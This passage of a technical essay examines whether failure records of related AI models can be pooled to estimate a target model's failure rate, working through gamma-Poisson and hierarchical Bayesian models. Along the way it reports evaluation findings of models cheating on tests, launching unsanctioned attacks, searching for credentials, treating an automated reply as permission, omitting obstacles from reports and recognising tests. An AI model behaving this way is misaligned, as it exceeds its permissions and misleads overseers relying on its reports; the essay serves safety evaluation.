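The same experiment suggests that the three models are misaligned for a common reason. The researchers took pairs of fixed answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each model towards the misaligned one. On ten held-out pairs, the average shifts were 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290, and each model shifted towards the misaligned answer on nine of the ten. All the answers came from the medical model, yet the finance and sports models shifted just as far. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the shifts agree more closely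 than the models' misalignment rates do.

Part of the cause may predate the fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations, the internal values they compute while reading a prompt, before any narrow fine-tuning. These activations could predict fine-grained alignment scores afterwards, so an analyst who finds prompts that cause failures in one sibling should try them on the others. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that, for this behaviour, the details of the run matter less than the starting model and the data.

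However, the training data can matter in ways that no analyst would list. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. A small number of aligned examples at first appeared to erase it almost immediately, but after the researchers normalised the data without changing its meaning, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. If results like these are typical, a sibling model's failure record may stop applying after brief further fine-tuning, and two developers who believe they used equivalent data may get different models.

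*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight misaligned behaviours across 8 open-weight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different mixes of these behaviours. In Lindley and Novick's terms, two fine-tunes may be exchangeable in their total rate of misaligned answers but not in how often they deceive a user. Domingues and colleagues also warn that misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can conflate misalignment with a loss of ability. So an analyst should not pool rates from different studies of emergent misalignment as though they were counts of one thing.

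Even fine-tunes on identical data can differ widely. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the same examples, changing only the random choices. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On a test of whether the copies noticed that swapping a sentence's subject and object changes its meaning, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

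Judging those 100 copies exchangeable is about as safe as such a judgement can be, because only random choices distinguish them. It still isn't much help with forecasting. If quantities are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest, so the chance that the hundredth copy scores above or below all of the other 99 is at most 2 in 100. An analyst who had tested 99 copies could therefore give a valid 98% interval for the last one, but on the second test that interval would run from roughly 0% to 66%. The scores on the standard test did not indicate such a wide range.

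The evidence supports partial pooling among models fine-tuned from the same base on similar data, with a separate rate for each kind of failure. The variance between these models should be larger for behaviour that the fine-tuning data did not cover, as the BERT result shows.

### Traits that pass between siblings

Models with the same starting weights can also influence each other later, if one is trained on another's output. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write number sequences. A "student" fine-tuned from the same base on those numbers alone became much more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. The method also transmitted misalignment, but it mostly failed when the teacher and student had different base models.

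A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let both models start from weights θ, and let the teacher's weights change by a small amount d as it acquires the trait. To a first approximation, its outputs on some input change by Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at θ. The student now trains to reproduce those outputs, and its first small step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

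d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which cannot be negative. So whatever the inputs are about, imitation never moves the student away from the teacher's change to begin with, and nearly always moves it partly along it. If the student starts from other weights, its matrix of derivatives is different and nothing forces the overlap to be positive.

The calculation covers only small steps and a student that sees the teacher's full output probabilities. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues later studied students that see only the sampled text. They traced the effect to a small set of tokens where teachers with different traits would have written something different. Masking those tokens mostly removed the transfer, as did small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts, so this transfer is easy to block.

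Subliminal learning shows that a failure can spread within a family of models through data that look harmless. It isn't evidence that siblings fail at similar rates, because the teacher had the trait and the student didn't until it trained on the teacher's output. The analyst should record which models produced training data for which others, and if a target learned from a sibling's output, should give that sibling's record more weight than the records of the other fine-tunes. Two models trained from one recipe with different seeds don't share starting weights, so failures should rarely spread between them this way.

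### Retraining a recipe with a new seed

Models retrained with different seeds come closest to having a physical justification for exchangeability, because a random number generator chooses the seeds. The judgement is also extendible to more models, since the developer could always draw another seed.

Most evidence on how much models trained with the same recipe differ comes from small models. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, for a total of 50 runs including the five original models. Training followed a very consistent course across seeds, apart from some outlying runs. The largest open model that Uppadhyay and colleagues tested has 122 billion parameters, about 300 times as many as the largest in *PolyPythias*. Repeating a training run at that scale is expensive, and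 developers rarely publish more than one.

Ten seeds are also too few to show how bad an unlucky one can be. By the same reasoning as for the copies of BERT, an eleventh seed has a 2 in 11 chance, or 18%, of falling outside the range of the first ten. Even when averages are consistent, an occasional run can fail much more often, and such runs are the main concern in safety work.

The evidence therefore supports partial pooling with a small variance between seeds for skills that the developer's tests cover. The BERT result is a reason to choose a much larger variance for rare failures. With that variance, a long record from one seed would only moderately narrow the forecast for the next seed.

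Selection can undermine exchangeability even among models trained with the same recipe. If a developer trains five such models and releases the one with the fewest failures, the released model is no longer exchangeable with the other four, and its failure rate in the developer's own tests will be lower than its true rate. The harm depends on what the developer selected for. The copies of BERT had standard scores within 1.2 percentage points of each other, and there is no reason to think that choosing the highest scorer would have found a copy that handled word order correctly.

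### Successive models from one developer

Successive models usually share a developer, many of its methods and some of its data. Whether they also share starting weights is often unknown, since it can't be inferred from a version number.

The comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra weighs against carrying over a predecessor's record. In AISI's simulations, Astra completed supply-chain attacks 4.6 times as often as Sol, and GPT-5.5, an earlier model, completed none. That ratio is well above the 2.7 that a standard deviation of 0.5 per version would usually allow. In OpenAI's scope test the order is reversed, with 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. Astra also had fewer flags in the coding simulation, 34 to Sol's 73. If the two models performed the same number of tasks and flags are independent, a split this uneven would have a probability well under 1 in 1,000 for models with equal rates.

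No single effect can describe the change from Sol to Astra in these results, because the sign of the effect depends on the test. Uppadhyay and colleagues found this kind of interaction between model and benchmark for accuracy on reasoning tests, and here it appears for misbehaviour. The broad averages still support OpenAI's general claim that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace settings. But Socket notes that in the simulated coding work, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, even though it received fewer flags overall.

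The interaction may arise partly because developers learn from failures. OpenAI based its scope test on an incident in which its own models had misbehaved. If it also trained Astra to avoid that kind of behaviour, Sol's record on the test shows what OpenAI set out to fix, and is little evidence about failures that nobody had noticed. An old model's failures might even lower the forecast for the new one if the developer has worked on them, whereas pooling assumes that they raise it.

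A rise in capability has the opposite effect. The rate of completed attacks is the probability that the model attempts one, multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds. Suppose, as an invented figure, that both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs. Sol's 6.3% would then mean that 21% of its attempts succeeded, and Astra's 29.2% that 97% did, so skill could explain the whole difference. AISI's results don't fully fit this explanation, because Astra also had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity than the earlier models.

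Skill can change that fast. AISI later tested models, with their safeguards disabled, on Zero Energy, a hardened simulation of a company's network. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Sol's record of zero break-ins would have been worthless as evidence about Astra. An analyst can spot this problem in advance by asking whether the older model was skilled enough to cause the kind of failure being studied. Likewise, under the EU Code, a developer can't count a clearly more capable model as "similarly safe or safer" than its predecessor.

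Successive models can differ in exposure. In the same test, the median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the two models misbehaved equally often per run, the newer one would misbehave 2.8 times as often per hour.

Neighbouring versions of a model can be much more alike. The newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, which found GPT-6.2 Astra similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. However, the newer model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The second change weakens the comparison, because a model can match another's score either by behaving as well or by being better at recognising the test.

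Successive models therefore support weak partial pooling, done separately for each kind of failure and allowing for changes of a factor of five or more between versions. An old model's record can also be used to choose what to test. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing Astra, but added that a full assessment requires spotting failures that did not occur in earlier models. Astra, for example, often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

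### Models from different developers

For models from different developers, the evidence of common causes is strong and the evidence of similar rates is weak.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, the figure would be 33% if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong ones. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

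Models that agree on wrong answers don't necessarily agree on harmful actions. Some questions have a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key, and any good model will choose the same answer. This common cause lies in the test and would disappear if the two models faced different questions.

Uppadhyay and colleagues ranked languages by how well each of seven models did in them, and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. The median over the benchmarks was about 0.75, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.7 between two models. So models from four providers struggled with largely the same languages, which tended to be those with the fewest resources online. Yet the models were not equally good, since differences between them accounted for most of the variance in scores on the same tests of understanding.

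AISI's cybersecurity tests show the same pattern. Every model in its July study tried to cheat at least some of the time. But on the challenge behind the incident that AISI disclosed in August, Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, and five of the other models had none. About half of the runs by Mythos 5 and those five models were Mythos 5's. If all those runs had been independent and equally likely to fail, the chance of all nine failures occurring in Mythos 5's runs would have been about 1 in 900. The runs were not independent, so the contrast is less decisive than this calculation suggests.

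Zou and Liu (2026) measured shared error between developers more directly in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* They gave models the description of a small dataset, asked for a prior mean and standard deviation for each coefficient in a regression, and compared the means with the coefficients from the full data. The errors of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with each other, and the errors of repeated draws from the same model had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. At a correlation of 0.93, the formula for the effective number of systems implies that 20 draws are equivalent to 1.07 independent ones. Consistent with this, the average of 20 draws from the Gemini model was no more accurate than a single draw.

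An analyst who combined the draws as independent evidence would overestimate the precision of the result. With 20 equally uncertain draws, the standard method of multiplying their distributions shrinks the calculated standard error by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, but does not reduce the error the draws share. Zou and Liu prove that with enough draws, the resulting interval almost certainly excludes the true value.

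Zou and Liu also found much of the cause of this correlation. In housing data, for example, homes with more rooms tend to be larger. A regression coefficient for rooms should describe the effect of an extra room in a home of the same size, but the models tended to give the overall relationship between price and rooms. This mistake accounted for 97% of the squared error on one housing dataset. After Zou and Liu removed the part of the errors that lay in this mistake's direction, the correlation between models fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. So the two vendors' models had made the same mistake, and much of the remaining error was specific to each model.

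The result is limited evidence about failures, because most of the experiments used only the small Gemini model, and Zou and Liu did not test whether two frontier models share errors to the same extent. The high correlations in one of their tests are also partly due to its design. The true coefficients were random numbers, so two models that both guessed values close to zero would be wrong by nearly the same amounts without any shared misconception. The housing result is more convincing because the researchers could identify the cause and remove it.

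An analyst pooling failure data across developers should therefore use a wide distribution of failure rates and treat a new developer's model as another draw from it. Capability is probably a better covariate than release date. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, so models released in the same month can differ in capability. Because models can fail from common causes, the analyst should also include a prompt effect, which they can estimate if all the models get the same prompts. For the same reason, two models from different companies are not independent checks on each other.

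### The five cases compared

| Case | Similar failure rates? | Common causes? | Pooling that the evidence supports | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same weights, different deployments | Yes for identical inputs and settings, but overall rates can differ several-fold | Very likely, since every deployment has the same weights | Complete pooling for the same tasks, tools, instructions and safeguards; partial pooling otherwise | A new tool or a missing safeguard; a model that recognises tests |
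| Fine-tunes of one base | Sometimes, if the training data are similar; on untested skills, even copies trained on the same data can differ enormously | Often, with some of the cause already in the base | Partial pooling by kind of fine-tuning data and kind of failure | Small differences in the data; a later round of fine-tuning; a total that hides different failures |
| One recipe, new seeds | Probably for ordinary skills, on evidence from small models; unknown for rare failures | Likely through the shared data, but not through shared starting weights | Partial pooling, with a larger variance for rare failures | Release of the best of several runs; an occasional outlying seed |
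| Successive models from one developer | Unreliable; the better model can depend on the test | Likely, except where the developer has fixed the cause | Weak partial pooling for each kind of failure, with wide drift | A jump in capability; training against known failures; a new kind of failure |
| Different developers | Weak evidence, with large differences on one shared challenge | Strong evidence for wrong answers, and some for cheating in tests | A wide common distribution, with capability as a covariate and prompt effects | Treating the developers' results as independent; differences in capability or test conditions |

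## Turning the judgement into an estimate of a failure rate

An analyst who has judged the target and the five related models exchangeable still has to choose the common distribution from which their failure rates come. The analyst picks a family of distributions, then decides which member describes the group. The usual choice for failure rates is the gamma family, because it makes the calculation easy enough to do by hand.

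### The gamma-Poisson update

A Gamma(a, b) distribution for a failure rate λ has a density proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ).

Its mean is a/b and its standard deviation is √a/b, so the between-system spread (standard deviation divided by mean) is 1/√a. Now suppose a system has x failures in exposure T. The Poisson formula makes the probability of that count proportional to λ^x e^(−λT). Multiplying the two expressions gives

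λ^(a+x−1) e^(−(b+T)λ),

which is a Gamma(a + x, b + T) density. The update adds the failures to a and the exposure to b, as if the group had contributed an earlier record of a failures in b runs. The posterior mean is

(a + x)/(b + T) = [b/(b + T)] × (a/b) + [T/(b + T)] × (x/T).

The estimate is an average of the group's mean and the system's own observed rate, weighted in proportion to b and T respectively. For a group with mean m and spread s, the group's evidence is worth b = 1/(ms²) runs, so doubling the spread cuts b to a quarter.

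### Three spreads, three answers

The five related models had 10 failures in 5,000 runs, so the analyst might set the group's mean failure rate at 0.002. The target had no failures in 1,000 runs.

| Between-system spread | a | b | Weight on the group's mean | Target's estimated rate | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2,000 | 2/3 | 0.0013 | 0.0026 |
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 1/3 | 0.0007 | 0.0020 |
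| 2 | 0.25 | 125 | 1/9 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |

The highest estimate is six times the lowest, and only the spread differs between the rows.

The upper bound falls as the spread rises, so an analyst who picks a large spread to be cautious about the related models gets a more reassuring result for the target. At a spread of 2 the bound is 0.0011, although the target's clean record alone supports only 0.0030. This happens because a gamma distribution with a = 0.25 puts about a fifth of systems below a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and a clean record makes it likely that the target is one of the very good ones. The bound therefore still depends heavily on the group, through the assumption that near-perfect systems are common in it.

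With enough runs of the target, the choice of spread would hardly affect the estimate. If the target had 150 failures in 100,000 runs, its estimated failure rate would be 0.0015 for all three spreads.

### What five counts reveal about the spread

The related models' counts contain some information about the spread. If every model had the same rate, their counts would vary only by chance, and the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. Differences between the true rates add to this:

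variance of counts = mean count + (mean count × spread)².

The counts 2, 3, 1, 4 and 0 have a mean of 2 and a sample variance of 2.5. Matching moments means solving 2.5 = 2 + 4s², which gives a spread s of about 0.35. Then a = 8 and b = 4,000, and the target's estimated failure rate is 8/5,000, or 0.0016.

However, five systems barely constrain the spread. If one of the worst model's four failures had happened to the model with none, the counts would be 2, 3, 1, 3 and 1. These vary less than chance alone would predict, so moment matching would put the spread at 0, and the target's estimate would be 0.0020. If one of the failures of the model with two had happened to the worst model instead, the spread would be 0.71 and the target's estimate would be 0.0010.

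With the mean kept at 0.002, the five counts are about 19 times as probable with no spread as with a spread of 2, so the analyst has a decent reason to reject the bottom row of the table. But they are only 2.3 times as probable with no spread as with a spread of 1, and the target's estimate falls from 0.0020 to 0.0007 as the spread rises from 0 to 1.

A much larger group allows a better estimate. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) applies the gamma-Poisson model to about a hundred models of hard drive, whose failure rates differ by more than a factor of ten. The analysis predicts each drive model's rate from features such as its manufacturer, capacity and year of introduction, then treats the ratio of the actual rate to the predicted rate as a draw from a gamma distribution. This assumes that drive models are conditionally exchangeable.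 The method forecast failures in held-out years far better than complete pooling did. Testers of AI models seldom have a hundred comparable systems, so how they set the spread matters more.

### Fitting the group's parameters or averaging over them

Empirical Bayes fits a and b to the data and then treats them as known. The standard ways to fit them include moment matching and maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed counts most probable. For the five invented counts, this probability keeps rising as the spread shrinks to zero, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the spread is 0. The target's estimated rate becomes 0.0020, and the fitted model gives it no uncertainty.

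Full hierarchical Bayes puts a hyperprior on a and b, or on the mean and spread, and averages over their possible values, giving more weight to those that fit the counts well. In a simplified example, the mean is fixed at 0.002 and the spread is 0.5, 1 or 2, with equal prior probability. After updating on all six counts, including the target's, the probabilities are 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, and the target's estimate is 0.0010. With prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 the estimate would be 0.0012, and with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 it would be 0.0007. The choice of hyperprior still matters, but less than choosing a single spread did, because the counts lower the probability of a spread of 2.

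Analysts can also use a spread from outside the data, such as one estimated from a larger set of older models, and defend it separately.

With enough systems, empirical and hierarchical Bayes can agree closely. Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, applied both to 23 sources of data on nuclear plants losing outside power. Each method gave an average of 0.09 events per year and a 90% interval from 0.02 to 0.2. They caution that the two do not always agree this well and that hierarchical intervals tend to be wider, because they include uncertainty about the group's parameters. With five or six systems that uncertainty is large, so an analyst who uses empirical Bayes should at least repeat the calculation with several values of the spread.

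### The assumptions behind Germany's reliability database

The German database that combines failure records from nuclear plants is called ZEDB, and it uses a hierarchical model. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, reviewed its mathematics and wrote their own software to check its results. In their notation, each plant has a failure rate λᵢ, Q stands for the parameters of the distribution from which the rates come, and Xᵢ is the number of failures at plant i. The model needs two conditional-independence assumptions:

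- Given Q, a plant's rate is independent of the other plants' rates and failure counts.
- Given its own rate, a plant's failure count is independent of Q and of the other plants' rates and counts.

With these, the probability distribution of the target plant's rate λ₀ is proportional to

P(X₀ | λ₀) ∫ P(λ₀ | q) ∏ᵢ [ ∫ P(Xᵢ | λᵢ) P(λᵢ | q) dλᵢ ] P(q) dq,

where the product runs over the other plants. This is the hierarchical model that de Finetti's theorem produces, except that the unknown distribution G now has to belong to one family, and q picks out a member of it.

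The assumption about rates follows from exchangeability if the analyst's judgement extends to an unlimited number of plants. Exchangeability of the systems' rates doesn't justify the assumption about counts, which is about how the data arose. That assumption fails if one system's failure can cause another's, as when AISI's agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left on a public site. It also fails when all the models take the same prompts.

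Hofer argued that models of this kind rest on a "wrong chance mechanism" and proposed another. Bunea and colleagues reply that his alternative treats the plants' rates as independent at one point and as independent only given Q at another. Both can hold only if the rates don't depend on Q, in which case one plant's record would give no information about another's.

### Why the hyperprior persists

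Each of the other plants supplies only one failure rate drawn from the common distribution, however long it runs, so the analyst can never update the hyperprior with more rates than there are other plants. Bunea and colleagues conclude that with around ten plants the data never outweigh the hyperprior.

Data from a few systems give only a rough estimate of how much failure rates vary between systems. If the logarithms of the rates are normally distributed and known exactly, a 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five systems, 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten, and 0.9 to 1.2 times with a hundred. Within the interval, the weight given to each value depends on the hyperprior.

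In the abstract of a later version, *Two-stage Bayesian models* (2005), Bunea, Charitos and colleagues make the stronger claim that observations will never dominate the hyperprior's effect. This is true of the other plants' records, but the target's own record does eventually dominate, as in the example with 100,000 runs.

### A ridge with no edge

The gamma distribution adds a numerical difficulty. If a and b increase while a/b stays the same, the mean doesn't change but the spread shrinks. Once the spread is small, shrinking it further hardly changes the probability of the counts. The likelihood therefore has a long ridge that continues however large a and b become. In the invented example, the likelihood increases all the way along the ridge.

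If the hyperprior is flat in a and b, this endless ridge has infinite total weight, and the posterior is not a proper probability distribution. Analysts therefore truncate, considering only values of a and b inside some rectangle, which becomes part of the assumptions. Bunea and colleagues cite a 1995 review of the corresponding Swedish method, in which different ranges changed the median and the 95th percentile of the failure rate by up to a factor of five.

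Their own comparison shows a smaller effect. For three plants with a single failure among them, the upper limit of their range for b was 5,000 hours, while ZEDB's was about 91,000. The two medians differed by about a fifth (0.00021 and 0.00026 failures per hour), but their 5th percentile was less than a third of ZEDB's.

Bunea and colleagues' first data set has 18 failures at 12 plants that each ran for 24,000 hours. For these data, the formula for the gamma likelihood gives a shallow peak near a = 1 and b = 15,000 hours, outside the range they used, so they go too far in describing the likelihood as having no maximum. Beyond the peak, the likelihood drops to about an eighteenth of its maximum and then levels off, so the weight along the ridge is still infinite and the choice of range matters.

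The ridge also makes simulations slow to converge. Kelly and Atwood found a correlation of 0.98 between a and b in their example with 23 sources, and two simulations of the same model still disagreed after more than a million steps. When they rewrote the model in terms of the mean and the spread, the simulations agreed within a couple of thousand steps. The rewritten model also makes the hyperprior easier to discuss, since an engineer may have an opinion about how much failure rates vary but is unlikely to have one about b.

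### Counting the target twice

In 1987 Vaurio proposed a simpler method, which uses the whole group of plants to choose a gamma prior by moment matching and then updates it with the target's record. Bunea and colleagues consider it elegant but list several faults. It does not work with only two plants or when no plant has had a failure, and it uses the target's data twice. Their sharpest criticism is that it understates the target's risk when the target has a low observed rate and the other plants have high ones.

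In the invented example, moment matching on the five related models gave a spread of 0.35 and an estimate of 0.0016 for the target. If the analyst includes the target's record of zero failures when fitting the group, the mean drops to 0.0017 and the spread rises to 0.6, because the zero makes the group look more varied. The related models then have less influence, and the target's estimate falls to 0.0010. The target's record has lowered its estimate twice, first by changing the prior and then through the update. The further the target's observed failure rate is below the others', the larger the spread becomes and the less the others' failures raise the target's estimate.

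Full hierarchical Bayes also uses the target's count to infer the spread, but it does so in a single joint calculation that allows for the possibility that the spread is small and the target's count was low by chance. It gives an estimate even when no system has failed, although that estimate depends largely on the hyperprior.

### The choice of distribution

Analysts often replace the gamma distribution with a lognormal, in which the logarithms of the rates are normally distributed. Bunea and colleagues prefer the lognormal because its likelihood usually has a clear peak, so any sensible range that includes the peak gives nearly the same answer. This advantage disappears when there is little data. For the three plants with one failure, they could see no peak, and two versions of the hyperprior that they considered sound gave 95th percentiles of 0.00025 and 0.00015 failures per hour.

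Kelly and Atwood's second example shows how much the choice can matter. They reanalysed data on digital control equipment whose failure rates varied greatly between sources. A "diffuse" hyperprior in the table spreads its weight over a wide range of values.

| Distribution of rates across sources | Mean rate | Median rate | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamma, diffuse hyperprior | 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.00000007 to 0.43 |
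| Lognormal, hyperprior chosen from the data | 0.29 | 0.007 | 0.00009 to 0.49 |
| Lognormal, diffuse hyperprior | 1.1 | 0.007 | 0.00006 to 0.55 |

The medians and the upper ends of the intervals are similar, but the means differ by a factor of twelve, and the last mean lies outside its interval. A lognormal distribution's mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log rates, so a small probability of a very large σ can account for most of the mean. The gamma distribution can represent such varied rates only if its shape parameter a is small (0.24 on average here), which concentrates probability near zero and lowers the mean. For the 23 sources of power-loss data, which varied much less, the two families gave similar means, 0.09 and 0.10 per year.

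The probability that a new system fails on its next run is the mean of the distribution, and so is its expected number of failures per run. Kelly and Atwood suggest that the median may be more representative when rates vary this much. The median is more stable than the mean, but an analyst who reports only the median leaves the risk just as uncertain.

The choice of family also affects the estimate in the invented example. If the group has a mean of 0.002 and a spread of 2, the target's estimate is 0.0002 with a gamma distribution and about 0.0006 with a lognormal one. Nonparametric methods estimate the shape of the distribution from the data without assuming a family. *Performance of empirical Bayes estimation techniques used in probabilistic risk assessment* tests several methods on simulated and real nuclear data and reports that a nonparametric one can achieve smaller total squared errors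 than other Bayesian methods. However, six AI models provide far too little data to estimate the shape.

### What software for AI evaluations pools

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical Bayesian framework for AI test results, which AISI distributes as a package for logs from its own testing tool. The framework works with the log odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a model gets an item right. When failures are rare, the log odds of failure are almost the same as the log of the failure rate.

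One example compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. The statistical model draws the two language models' average scores from one distribution, each language model's coding and reasoning scores from another around its average, and its benchmark scores from a third. It therefore treats the language models as exchangeable, along with the subject areas within each language model and the benchmarks within each area.

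Another example covers four language models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents in three levels of difficulty. Some of its exchangeability assumptions are doubtful. Three of the four language models came from OpenAI, but the statistical model has no level for the developer. It also draws the effects of the easy, medium and hard levels from a common distribution, which fails the label-swap test because nobody would swap the forecasts for easy and hard tasks. The 11,650 results can correct much of the error, but ten failures would be too few to do so.

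The GAIA results also showed a problem with treating runs as independent. On most tasks the AI models either succeeded every time or failed every time, and Luettgau and colleagues found that a statistical model fitted much better when it gave each task its own success probability. If an AI agent's failures cluster on a few tasks in the same way, the Poisson formula understates how much its failure count varies by chance, and the analyst will mistake some of that chance variation for a difference between systems.

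Their hyperpriors need checking before anyone uses them for rare failures. In a third example, with one language model, the hyperprior on the spread between subject areas gives 95% of its weight to values below 0.2 in log odds. The areas' estimated scores were 47% and 84%, which are 1.8 apart on that scale. Those estimates stayed close to the observed scores because there were thousands of questions, but a target with 1,000 runs and no failures has too little data for that. If an analyst used a spread of 0.1 for the invented models, the target's estimate would be 0.00196, almost the same as the related models' average.

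The prior for the overall average is also unsuitable. It is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in log odds, which puts 95% of its weight on failure rates between 12% and 88%. A failure rate of 0.002 is more than six standard deviations from the mean. The *Statistical Models* page of the HiBayES documentation shows how to change these settings and offers other priors for the spread when the standard ones are too informative. Users can also write their own models. They still have to judge whether the groups are exchangeable, because the software doesn't decide which groups to pool.

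Later work uses the same kind of model for other questions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), on ending evaluations early to save money, treats evaluation settings as exchangeable and pools the effects of stopping early across them, with software based on HiBayES. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, and partially pools the results of five tasks, which it treats as exchangeable. AISI has also proposed models that use automated graders to score a system and estimate the graders' reliability at the same time. This matters for failure data because a grader's mistakes can change x before any pooling begins.

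Other tools don't pool across systems in this way. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives each test item its own prior and lets earlier evidence inform that prior "when justified", which leaves the justification to the user. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a package that mainly uses frequentist methods, which don't require a prior.

Estimating an untested model's performance from that of its relatives is still mostly a proposal in this literature. Luettgau and colleagues list predicting one model's capabilities from those of another model from the same developer or family as a possible extension of HiBayES. To estimate failure rates this way, an analyst can write a custom statistical model with a gamma or lognormal distribution, an exposure term and levels for lineage, but will have to choose the hyperprior for each level with data from very few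 systems.

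## What goes wrong when the systems are not exchangeable

If the target is not exchangeable with the related systems, pooling pulls its estimated failure rate towards an average that does not apply to it. This can make a dangerous target look safe or a safe one look dangerous. Pooling can also make the analyst far too certain of the wrong rate.

### Two failures in a hundred runs

In a hypothetical example, a target system fails twice in 100 runs, and the analyst uses a gamma prior with a mean of 0.002 from the related systems. The update adds the target's failures to the prior's shape, a, and its runs to the prior's rate, b. If the prior's coefficient of variation is 0.5, the estimated failure rate is 6/2,100, or 0.0029 per run. If it is 1, the estimate is 3/600, or 0.005. The target's own record gives 2/100, or 0.02.

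Suppose also that the developer will release the system only if its failure rate is below 0.01. The last two figures in the top row are based on a flat prior.

| Basis | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound | Probability that the rate is above 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target's own record | 0.02 | 0.063 | 92% |
| Pooled, spread 1 | 0.005 | 0.0105 | 6% |
| Pooled, spread 0.5 | 0.0029 | 0.0050 | 0.003% |

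Judged only on its own record, the target probably misses the limit, but an analyst who uses a spread of 0.5 would put the chance of a miss at about 1 in 30,000. Most of this certainty comes from the prior, which has the weight of 2,000 runs compared with the target's 100 and makes a rate of 0.02 practically impossible.

The pooled estimate may be right. A system with a true failure rate of 0.002 fails two or more times in 100 runs about 2% of the time, and if the target is like the other systems, bad luck is a good explanation for its failures. But if the target has a tool or skill that the others lack, the same calculation gives an estimate that is wrong by a factor of seven.

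The error shrinks as the target accumulates runs. If the target's true failure rate is 0.02 and it keeps failing at exactly that rate, the pooled estimate is too low by 0.018 × b/(b + T) after T runs.

| Runs of the target | Failures | Estimate, spread 0.5 | Estimate, spread 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2 | 0.0029 | 0.0050 |
| 400 | 8 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 0.0100 | 0.0157 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 0.0140 | 0.0180 |
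| 16,000 | 320 | 0.0180 | 0.0195 |

With a spread of 0.5, the target system has to fail 32 times before the estimate reaches half the system's true failure rate. The error is largest when the target's record is short, which is also when an analyst most wants to pool.

Estimates that are too high are also slow to correct. With the same prior, the estimate for a target that never fails falls to 0.0002 only after 18,000 runs.

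### Why false reassurance costs most

A false alarm usually leads to more testing, which tends to correct it, but the developer loses time and money and may abandon a good system. False reassurance leads to release, and the error is then discovered through failures in use. If the target in the example ran a million times after release, the developer would expect about 2,900 failures and get about 20,000.

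A safety argument is a case that a system's failure rate is below some limit. A false alarm prevents the developer from making that case even though it is true. False reassurance leads the developer to make it when it is false, and other people then rely on it and may use the estimate in their own calculations. Suppose an engineer installs two pumps so that one can take over from the other, and estimates each pump's failure probability at a seventh of its true value. If the pumps fail independently, the estimated probability that both fail is 1/49 of the true value.

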